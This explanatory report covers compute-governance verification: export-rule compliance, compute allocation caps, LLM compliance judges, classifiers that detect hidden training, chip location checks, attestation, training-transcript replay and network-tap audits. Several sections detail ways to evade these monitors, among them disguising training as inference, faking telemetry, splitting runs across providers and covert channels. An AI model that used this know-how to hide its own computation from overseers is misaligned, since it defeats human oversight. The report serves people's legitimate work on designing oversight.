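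The duty to investigate customers is wider than the test for a licence, since the Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those places. A Shanghai fund's 5% stake therefore belongs in the customer's file but probably does not make the customer Chinese. A customer with no Chinese owners can still fall under the rule, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes covers remote access used to train models for restricted companies. An ownership register will not reveal, for example, that a French firm is renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese client.

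A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, and Jones Day points out that this includes awareness of a high probability. No sensor can measure awareness, but the bureau has added a presumption that is easy to code. If a data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. The exporter must resolve the matter before it ships anything, so software can hold a shipment automatically when a field in a form is empty. Monitoring may also affect whether an operator has knowledge in law, because the operator will find it hard to plead ignorance once its dashboard shows a Chinese customer at 11.9 million TPP and rising.

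Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts each user sees, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to the bureau. According to WilmerHale, the definition covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest, and excludes anything that generates new content. A shop would apparently lose the exemption if its recommender also wrote one-line product summaries, or if the shop lent its chips to another team, even for one night.

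The published text is also inconsistent. Its opening summary exempts recommenders outright, but Katten found a passage in the preamble under which operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Two competent programmers working from this text could write checks that give opposite results for the same customer on 18 February 2027, the day after the 90 days run out.

The interpretation of older rules also matters. The bureau maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a surprising claim of retroactive effect. WilmerHale describes a narrower position, in which the older requirement applies if, for instance, a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing. An operator that kept its 2024 usage logs could check them against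 the 50% threshold today.

Much of the routine work can still be automated. A program can add up TPP by customer, compare the sum with the limit and look for a licence number. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes companies that have a US headquarters or parent. Exporters must file monthly reports on shipments under that exclusion. The National Law Review (2026) lists the required fields, which could almost serve as database columns: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Because a later change of use can trigger the licence requirement, the operator has to keep checking the condition after delivery. Katten also recommends contracts that let the operator audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. Without such a right, an operator that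 cut off a customer might breach its own contract.

### Counting what the computing is for

A company could obey every limit on chips and training runs and still advance quickly through thousands of small experiments. This worries the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and wants companies to slow it down. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if companies delay only their training runs, better algorithms will pile up unused and produce a sudden jump when training resumes. The group proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among different uses, and that outside auditors verify the reports.

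Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, break this into three steps.

1. Logging. The company records every workload in a database, with its type, its user, the kind of chip and the chip-hours. Depending on the workload, the entry also includes details such as the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training.
2. Classification. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much hardware stood idle. A mixture of AI and human reviewers then sorts the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities research and development, meaning work that makes AI systems more able.
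3. Disclosure. The company publishes the resulting shares.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with invented figures for a company before and after it moves computing away from capabilities work. Both columns add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
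| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They propose a cap of 15% on the capabilities share from January 2027. By their rough estimate, it would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable policy. They are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. The company in their illustration would still be over the cap after the change.

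On the example cluster, 15% is 1,500 H100s, which would need about 195 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. But the number of chips a percentage cap allows also depends on what counts toward the total. The illustration includes idle hardware in its total, and Larsen and Dean count new racks not yet in use as idle. If the cap used the same total, the owner of the example cluster could install 2,000 more chips, leave them switched off and raise its capabilities allowance from 1,500 chips to 1,800.

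Distinguishing capabilities research from other research is a bigger problem. Larsen and Dean count computing as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also serves safety. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. For example, an experiment on why a model gives false answers may also show how to make it reason better.

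They reply that the exact definition matters little so long as nobody can use the "non-capabilities" share for work with large side effects on capabilities. But someone still has to judge those side effects, so the difficulty remains. Small disputes over classification could also decide whether a company complies. A company that reported 13% for capabilities and 11% for other research would exceed the cap if an auditor reclassified a fifth of the other research.

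The broad definition is easier to apply because it counts mixed work as capabilities research by default, so the reviewer does not have to weigh one purpose against another. However, safety research with useful by-products would use up the restricted allowance, even though the proposal is meant to encourage safety work.

Another gap, Lifland warns, is that a company could use its publicly deployed models for AI research and then bring the results in-house. In the logs, those hours would look like serving customers, by far the largest category in the "after" column. Auditors would have to rule out hidden compute and also check what some customers were doing.

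### Letting several models judge

Larsen and Dean would leave part of the sorting to AI. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) offers some early evidence on how well language models apply legal criteria. Dussert's "governance from metrics" treats compliance as a signal that software computes continuously from a system in use. GOVLLM, the open-source framework built on this idea, judges language models' answers to users. It does not examine computing jobs, but it includes a gate.

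The operator chooses criteria such as privacy or transparency and gives each one a weight and a minimum score. A judge, which is itself a language model, scores an answer from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the overall score is the weighted sum

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each w is a weight, each s is the score on one criterion, and the weights add up to 1. A model that falls below the minimum on any single criterion receives no more requests of that kind, however high its overall score. When several judges score the same answer and their overall scores differ by more than a set amount, the software refers the case to a person. Averaging would hide such disagreements. In one case a judge gave an answer 0 and another gave it 1, which averages to the same 0.5 as two lukewarm verdicts.

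Dussert tested four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as judges on a laptop. The test set had 49 prompts and responses covering five criteria, each annotated with the correct answers to four yes-or-no questions. Averaged over three orders of the questions, the models' rate of agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The largest model, Mistral 7B, did worst, but its stated reasons supported its scores about 93% of the time, so anyone reading its explanations would have had little warning. The best judge, Microsoft's phi4-mini, fell from 77.5% to 52.5% on privacy when the same four questions came in a different order. In earlier versions of the test, the small models tended to answer "compliant" by default, and some correctly described a violation but still marked the answer compliant.

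Assigning each criterion to the judge that was best at it raised agreement to 72.6%, compared with 61.8% for an average of all four judges. But Dussert chose those judges using the same cases that were then used to score the panel, which inflates the result. Because each criterion had only about ten cases, Dussert estimates that the true margin of error for a criterion is about 30 percentage points in either direction. Larger models might do much better, but the experiment did not include any.

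Dussert leaves it to future work to test whether disagreement between judges identifies the legally doubtful cases. It will probably miss some. Judges that share a tendency to answer "compliant" will agree with one another about a real violation, and no person will learn of it. In production, GOVLLM also sends each criterion to only one judge, so judges can't disagree about it. Scoring starts only after the user has received the answer, so a low score can protect only later users.

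### Which rules can close a gate

An automatic gate can enforce a rule when each of the rule's conditions is a measurement or a lookup and the action is easy to reverse. The permit rule qualifies once someone has defined what counts as a run. Parts of the remote-access rule qualify too. If a customer with a known Chinese parent already rents 750 H100s at one site and orders ten more, software can refuse the order until somebody enters a licence number. No running job stops, and the operator can correct a mistake within the hour. Software can also hold a job before it starts if its risk assessment is missing.

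Questions of purpose, harm, knowledge and disputed ownership should go to a person, with a deadline and a stated default if nobody answers. If a reviewer takes two days to decide whether a job on the example cluster is really safety research, the cluster performs computation equal to only about 7% of the EU threshold in that time. A designer could avoid the wait by having the gate trust the job's label, but then a customer could exempt a job by labeling it safety research.

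A person should also review a reported capabilities share of 15.3%, rather than leaving software to compare it with the 15% cap. The chip-hours behind the figure may be exact, but the percentage depends on how people and models sorted the jobs.

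## Measuring what a data centre is doing

The permit rule in the running example limits a training run to 10^25 FLOP, and the monitor has to calculate that total from what it can measure. The European Commission's formula for the total is C = N × L × H × U. The chip's peak speed H comes from the specification sheet, but the number of chips N, the duration L and the utilisation U have to come from the data centre. The monitor also has to determine whether the chips were training at all, who was using them and, for an export rule, which country they are in. Each signal in the table provides some of this information.

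| Signal | Contents | Recorder and interval | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation records | Customer, chip type, number of chips, hours | The compute provider, for every rental | The most a customer could have computed | What the chips did and how hard they worked |
| Accelerator telemetry | Activity, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds | Software on the server, typically every second | Whether a chip is busy, and often whether it is training | Whether the server's owner has faked the readings |
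| Power draw | Current or energy | A site meter, over minutes or hours; a probe on one chip, up to millions of times a second | The size of the load; on one chip, the type of work | At site level, whether the load is training or other heavy computing |
| Network traffic | Volume and timing of data between servers and to the internet | The provider's network equipment, every few seconds or minutes | Whether many chips are working on one job | What the data mean |
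| On-chip counters | Operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips | The chip, continuously; software reads the totals | The arithmetic actually performed | Which model it was for |

### Counting the operations

Billing records supply N and L, and customers would find them very hard or impossible to alter, according to Heim and colleagues. But the records don't contain U, so a cautious provider has to assume 100%. The example cluster would then perform 8.5 × 10^23 operations a day and could reach the threshold in just under 12 days. Billing records alone can therefore clear a customer who rents the cluster for 11 days, but after a 29-day rental they show only that the customer performed between zero and 2.5 × 10^25 operations. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who trained in that format could in theory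 cross the threshold in six days.

Nvidia's standard monitoring library, NVML, reports GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which the chip was running any program. This does not fill the gap, because a chip can show 100% while most of its arithmetic units wait for data. The example cluster, which works at 40% of its peak, might well show close to 100% throughout, and a monitor that put that number into the formula would overstate the run's computation by a factor of about 2.5.

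The counters inside the chip come closer to what the rule requires. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent over its links to other chips. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them. The profiling tool that reads them in full detail also adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours. Lighter tools report how busy the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are, and this is probably the most practical way to obtain U today.

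A site's electricity meter is too coarse to measure U, but it can be used to check N. At the power consumption given earlier, 10,000 H100s draw about 12.5 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the owner declares 10,000 chips and the computing halls draw 20 megawatts, there could be another 6,000 chips in the building. Meter readings can't distinguish training from a climate simulation or a large financial model, and a small run would be easy to miss. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, which is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about 1% of the example cluster's load.

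### From readings to a label

A monitor decides whether a job is training by using a workload classifier, a program that assigns the job to a category based on readings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, built several classifiers for jobs on an MIT supercomputer.

1. Seven sensors on each chip recorded its activity, memory use, temperatures and power. One minute of a job gave about 540 readings per sensor, or 3,780 numbers.
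2. The program reduced these to 28 features: how much each sensor's readings varied, and how each pair of sensors varied together.
3. It learned from jobs whose type the researchers already knew. The method was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount, and the trees then vote on the label.
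4. The researchers compared its labels with the true ones on data they had held back.

It was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job, but only 82% when it came from the start. A gate that has to decide early would therefore have to rely on the less accurate predictions. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at first because they all begin by loading and preparing data.

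Policy papers often cite a 95% accuracy figure for the MIT data. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which summarised each job from start to finish instead of sampling one minute. All 3,430 labelled jobs were AI training jobs, and the classifier had to name the neural network each one was training, such as a particular type of image-recognition model. Ansari describes the result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but the classifier never had to separate training from inference or from non-AI work, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would do so.

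The test was also easier than a regulator's task would be. The chips were Nvidia V100s, two generations older than the H100. The researchers ran the labelled jobs themselves using common public models, and nobody tried to disguise the jobs. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 sets of readings. Weiss and colleagues apparently divided these at random between training and testing, without keeping each job's readings together. The classifier may therefore have been tested on jobs whose readings from another chip were in its training data. Heim and colleagues, who cite the 95% more carefully, add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if every false positive could be reported to a regulator.

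### Separating training from inference

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a regulator could tell if a chip is training a model. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from one in a laptop to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. The jobs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation, and nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Using only nine NVML readings taken once a second, a random forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the samples that were not training. It also worked on chip types missing from its training data, with more than 99% accuracy on undisguised jobs.

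Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. They slowed the chips down, padded training with idle time and mixed it with inference. In the last round, the attacker could inspect the classifier's workings. Some of the classifier's measurements covered five seconds or more, so one trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, filling less than half of each. Tricks from this round evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the runs that used a trick absent from its training data.

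Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the regular exchanges of data between chips that training requires. This is encouraging, because any run near 10^25 FLOP needs hundreds or thousands of chips. But their largest machines had eight chips, and nobody has published such a test on anything like the example cluster. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet.

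These results hold only if the NVML readings are true. A cloud customer usually can't change them, but an owner who controls the server can fake the readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured the current from outside, with a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, a GPU similar to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

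The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update at the end of each training step, when the chip rewrites the model's weights. During the update, the chip moves data instead of calculating, so its power draw briefly dips. An attacker can make these dips rarer and shorter by training only a small add-on to the model and running a lot of inference between updates. The classifier detected training disguised this way between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip, the detection rate rose to at least 98%.

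The four disguise methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If the example cluster slowed by the same proportions, its 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, giving inspectors more time to find it.

Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work, which avoids having to guess what disguises an operator might use, but it depends on a clean recording of that work. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every sample of a run in which training shared the chip with inference. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have concluded that it was working. The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the models the EU threshold is meant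 to catch.

Monitors could also use timing measurements, which don't require trusting the server or the chip's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explored measurements based on how long a chip takes to compute and to access its memory. Other workloads running on the chip change these times, so the times can indicate how heavily the chip is being used.

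Even a perfect classifier would leave some cases unresolved. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and is then trained on their scores, so a legitimate run alternates between inference and training, much as a disguised one does. The label "training" also doesn't identify the model being trained, so it can't show whether two jobs belong to the same run.

### Whose computation it is

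Licences and penalties apply to companies, so a monitor has to connect each job to a legal owner. Compute providers already hold customers' names, addresses and payment details, the internet addresses they log in from, and in some cases identity documents. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. But few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so providers could investigate those few thoroughly. Banks do this with high-risk clients, sometimes commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a company. Chip suppliers are already expected to look into ownership under the American remote-access rule.

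Knowing the customer also makes it possible to add up that customer's computing across providers. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s from one company for ten days, saves the model, and continues for ten days at a second company and ten more at a third. Each provider records 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, so none reaches the 80% warning. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Moving the model is easy, since the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

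To catch a training run split across three providers, somebody has to receive reports from all three, in the same units and under the same customer identity. If the developer rents through three shell companies, the total will be correct only if identity checks have traced them to the same owner. Adding up everything a customer runs overcounts training. A company that serves a popular chatbot could pass 10^25 FLOP without training anything, so providers need to classify jobs before reporting them. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Seferis and Fist, who argue that regulators can detect runs split across providers as long as each provider can classify the work on its own chips. The total will omit computers that a developer owns and runs itself unless the law makes the developer report them.

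### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export rules depend on where chips are, and an owner can move them after a sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning doesn't help because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message.

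A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The server measures the time t between sending and receiving. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server can be at most

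d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the division by two accounts for the journey there and back.

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives a reply from one of them after 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.006 / 2 = 900 kilometres from the server. If the signal travels through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit is 600 kilometres. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, but it could be in Indonesia.

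A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because an owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, since a reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Johor. The authority needs a rule for chips that keep replying slowly, because smugglers will otherwise blame the delay on their internet connection.

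The test is also weaker near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so to show that it is not in China, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about 1 millisecond, including the time it needs to sign the reply. The method also assumes that the key is still inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

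Estimates of the cost vary but are low for an industry of this size. Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne that puts the cost below $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A trial with H100s, using servers rented from Google, has already worked.

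### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is as many as ten of the example clusters contain. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, though CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as covering only some of them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites in person after delivery.

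TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which reads telemetry without changing any settings and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It supports the older generation that includes the H100, but without this check.

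Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either. For now, the requirement is a condition that a supplier places on its customers, and Nvidia could relax it as easily as it imposed it.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information that their chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chip industry groups objected that the tracking would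 be burdensome and asked for a feasibility study first. Another objection is that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

The bill is close to passing but not yet law. By November 2026, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, with minimal changes. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

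Location and inventory checks do not show what a chip computes. If the example cluster stood in Frankfurt, all 10,000 serial numbers could match the register and every chip could respond to its landmark server on time, before and after the run crossed 10^25 FLOP on day 29. The checks also would not identify the customer, who might be renting the cluster from another continent. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only basic readings of that kind. But Nvidia has announced the requirement as a check on its chips' identity and location, not on their workloads.

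## Proving that the measurements are true and complete

Suppose the owner of the example cluster reports a single training run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit. The verifier has to establish whether the chips did the work in the report, and whether the company did any training that the report leaves out. Evidence on one question is rarely evidence on the other. For example, a signed log can show that a run took place as described, but it can't rule out that the company is keeping a second log.

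Most of the technical work goes into letting a verifier confirm that a developer obeyed a rule without learning the model's weights, its training data or the methods behind it. The simplest way to check the report would be to let the verifier repeat the run with the developer's weights, data and code, but this would cost as much as the original run, about $14 million in this example, and would give the developer's most valuable secrets to an outsider. If two rival countries have agreed on the limit, that outsider may be the party most eager to steal them.

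### Attestation

Attestation lets a chip identify itself and its software to a remote party. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files of any size. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret signing key in the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
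2. When the chip starts up, it runs its firmware (the low-level software built into it) only if the manufacturer has signed it. It also hashes the software it loads.
3. As in a location check, the verifier sends a new random number and the chip signs its reply. Here the reply is a report that also contains the chip's identity and the hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

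A hash identifies a program, but somebody must still examine the approved program to make sure it counts correctly. The hash also doesn't show how much work the program did, since an approved training program has the same hash on day 1 and day 29. To support the permit rule, the software would have to keep a running total of the work and include it in the signed report.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted memory, so a server's owner can't easily read or alter the work running on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the safety research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting it co-hosted in May, describes how a remote party can use this on some current accelerators to obtain proof that nobody has tampered with the code, that the expected model is loaded, and that both are running in an encrypted environment.

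These protections don't yet work well across many chips. According to the workshop report, current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights are several terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would fill at least 25 of them. The example run uses 10,000. For now, attestation is better at verifying which chip and software a company has than at protecting a whole frontier training run.

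The verifier must also trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controlled the manufacturer's keys could make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine chip. That trust may be acceptable when an American regulator checks an American company, but China would have little reason to trust Nvidia about American data centres. An owner with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract its secrets or bypass its protections.

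### Training transcripts and replay

Shavit's 2023 design goes further than attestation by recording what the chips computed. At random moments during training, about once every ten days, the firmware would pause each chip and hash the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could swap in harmless weights first. On the example cluster, this would produce about 29,000 hashes in 29 days, and each chip would have a 94% chance of producing at least one.

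A snapshot is useful because the weights depend almost entirely on the starting point, the data, the order of the data and the training settings. The developer keeps all of these in a training transcript, along with regular copies of the full weights, called checkpoints. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later, the two sides load parts of the transcript into a computer that both trust and that has no outside connection. They repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the resulting weights are very close to those in the second checkpoint.

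The transcript could also help expose a developer who splits one long run into two, a loophole in the coded version of the permit rule. Shavit would require every run to begin from random weights that a published formula generates from a short seed, so a run that starts from a half-trained model would fail the check. Developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so a workable rule would presumably allow this if they also supplied that model's transcript.

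Forgery is the main unsolved problem. The replay method comes from earlier research called proof of learning, which was meant to help developers prove that they own a model. Other researchers have already produced false transcripts that pass the original version's checks. A regulator faces a stronger opponent, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

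No version of the method is provably secure, but Shavit suggests two defences. The developer could commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know what weights will result, and the verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Committing in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data as it trains.

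The firmware also has to find the weights in memory and distinguish neural-network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to make that distinction and would exempt some chips from logging until one exists. Those chips would need another form of supervision.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier can't afford to replay everything, so it picks segments at random. As with inspections on random dates, if a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

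1 − (1 − f)^k

| Segments checked | 10% false | 1% false | 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the developer commits to every segment before learning which ones the verifier will check, and that a check always detects a false segment. The second assumption does not hold for forged transcripts, which can pass a check.

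Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for replays but require more storage, so a designer can't easily save on both. If the developer of the example model saves a checkpoint every hour, the run has about 700 segments. Finding a 10% falsehood with 95% confidence takes 29 replays, or about 4% of the original computation. Finding a 1% falsehood takes about 240 replays, or more than a third of the run. (This is slightly fewer than the formula gives, because the verifier never draws the same segment twice.) With a checkpoint every minute, 300 replays take only five hours of the cluster's work, but the developer has to store about 8,000 terabytes of weights instead of about 140.

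If the verifier only needs to limit the percentage of work it misses, the number of checks doesn't grow with the amount of work under inspection. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) counts this as a major advantage of sampling. But the permit rule sets an absolute limit, so the verifier can miss only a smaller fraction of a larger fleet's work and has to check more segments. On a fleet of 200,000 H100s, for example, 1% is 2,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five months.

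### Getting the same answer twice

Replay is much simpler if the second calculation matches the first exactly, but on GPUs it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. At the precision common in AI work, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 from left to right, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but it comes to 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. GPUs split sums among thousands of small processors and add up the pieces in whatever order they arrive. The differences are tiny, but they accumulate over a training run. If the verifier tolerates small mismatches, a cheater could hide something in them.

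One remedy is to force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured how much this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Training was 1.6% slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% slower with sequences of 8,192. At those rates, the example run would take between 11 hours and 2.4 days longer.

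Those figures cover only one way of dividing the work among chips. Developers of large models usually also split each layer's arithmetic among the chips in a server, which must then constantly combine their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested fixed-order settings for this step and found that they cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. They expect the effect on total training time to be small and propose new software to remove it, but they have not tested the prediction or the software.

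Cankaya proposes letting the chips run almost normally and reproducing their rounding afterwards. The developer records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work, and how many requests the chips processed together. A different computer can then use this record to imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters answering requests, using software not yet optimised for speed.

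### Network taps and a sealed audit room

Shavit's design assumes that both sides can trust the same cluster for the replay, which would be difficult for rival governments. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding any components, in a way that inspectors will almost certainly miss even with an electron microscope.

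Cankaya's working draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes a method that monitors network cables and aims to avoid the need for any chip that both sides have to trust. The developer may connect a group of servers to the outside only through a link with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through.

1. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
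2. The developer stores the traffic itself, or keeps what it needs to recreate it. It also writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which jobs.
3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
4. The developer feeds the matching traffic into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
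5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and tests it against the rule, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list.
6. If all three agree, the result leaves the room. When there is no violation, the result can be as short as the list of hashes checked.

The hashes act as commitments. They reveal nothing about the traffic, but if the developer later changes its account, the data it produces will no longer match them. If it can't produce the data, it fails the check. The system can also apply new tests to old records, so a developer that cheats today also has to pass tests written later.

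| Part | Why the verifier can rely on it | Why the developer can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | The verifier supplies it | The developer sees everything it sends and recalculates every hash |
| Gateway that forwards the tap's hashes | The verifier gets a copy of the forwarded signal and compares it with the original | The developer supplies it, and it retransmits the signal with new timing, which destroys hidden messages |
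| Clusters in the audit room | One of them is the verifier's own | One of them is the developer's own, and nothing leaves unless all agree |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both sides can inspect them, because they contain glass and simple optics but no computing | The same |

The clusters in the audit room need fast AI chips to repeat the computation, but the two sides might not fully trust even their own chips. Cankaya proposes putting a very simple trusted computer in charge of each set of chips. This computer gives the chips the inputs but not the developer's claimed output, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that output and has to do the calculation to match it.

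Some information can still leak. The verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong result, and the resulting disagreement among the three clusters would pass one bit to the verifier. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

The developer could try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks holding such channels below about a kilobit a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that speed, sending out the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model would take 50 years, but a page of text would take less than a minute, so a secret question and answer might still get through.

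Nobody has built the whole system. Stock exchanges and telephone networks routinely use network taps, but Cankaya lists unsolved problems as basic as how to install the taps securely and power them. The aim is to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware under inspection, and ideally below 1%.

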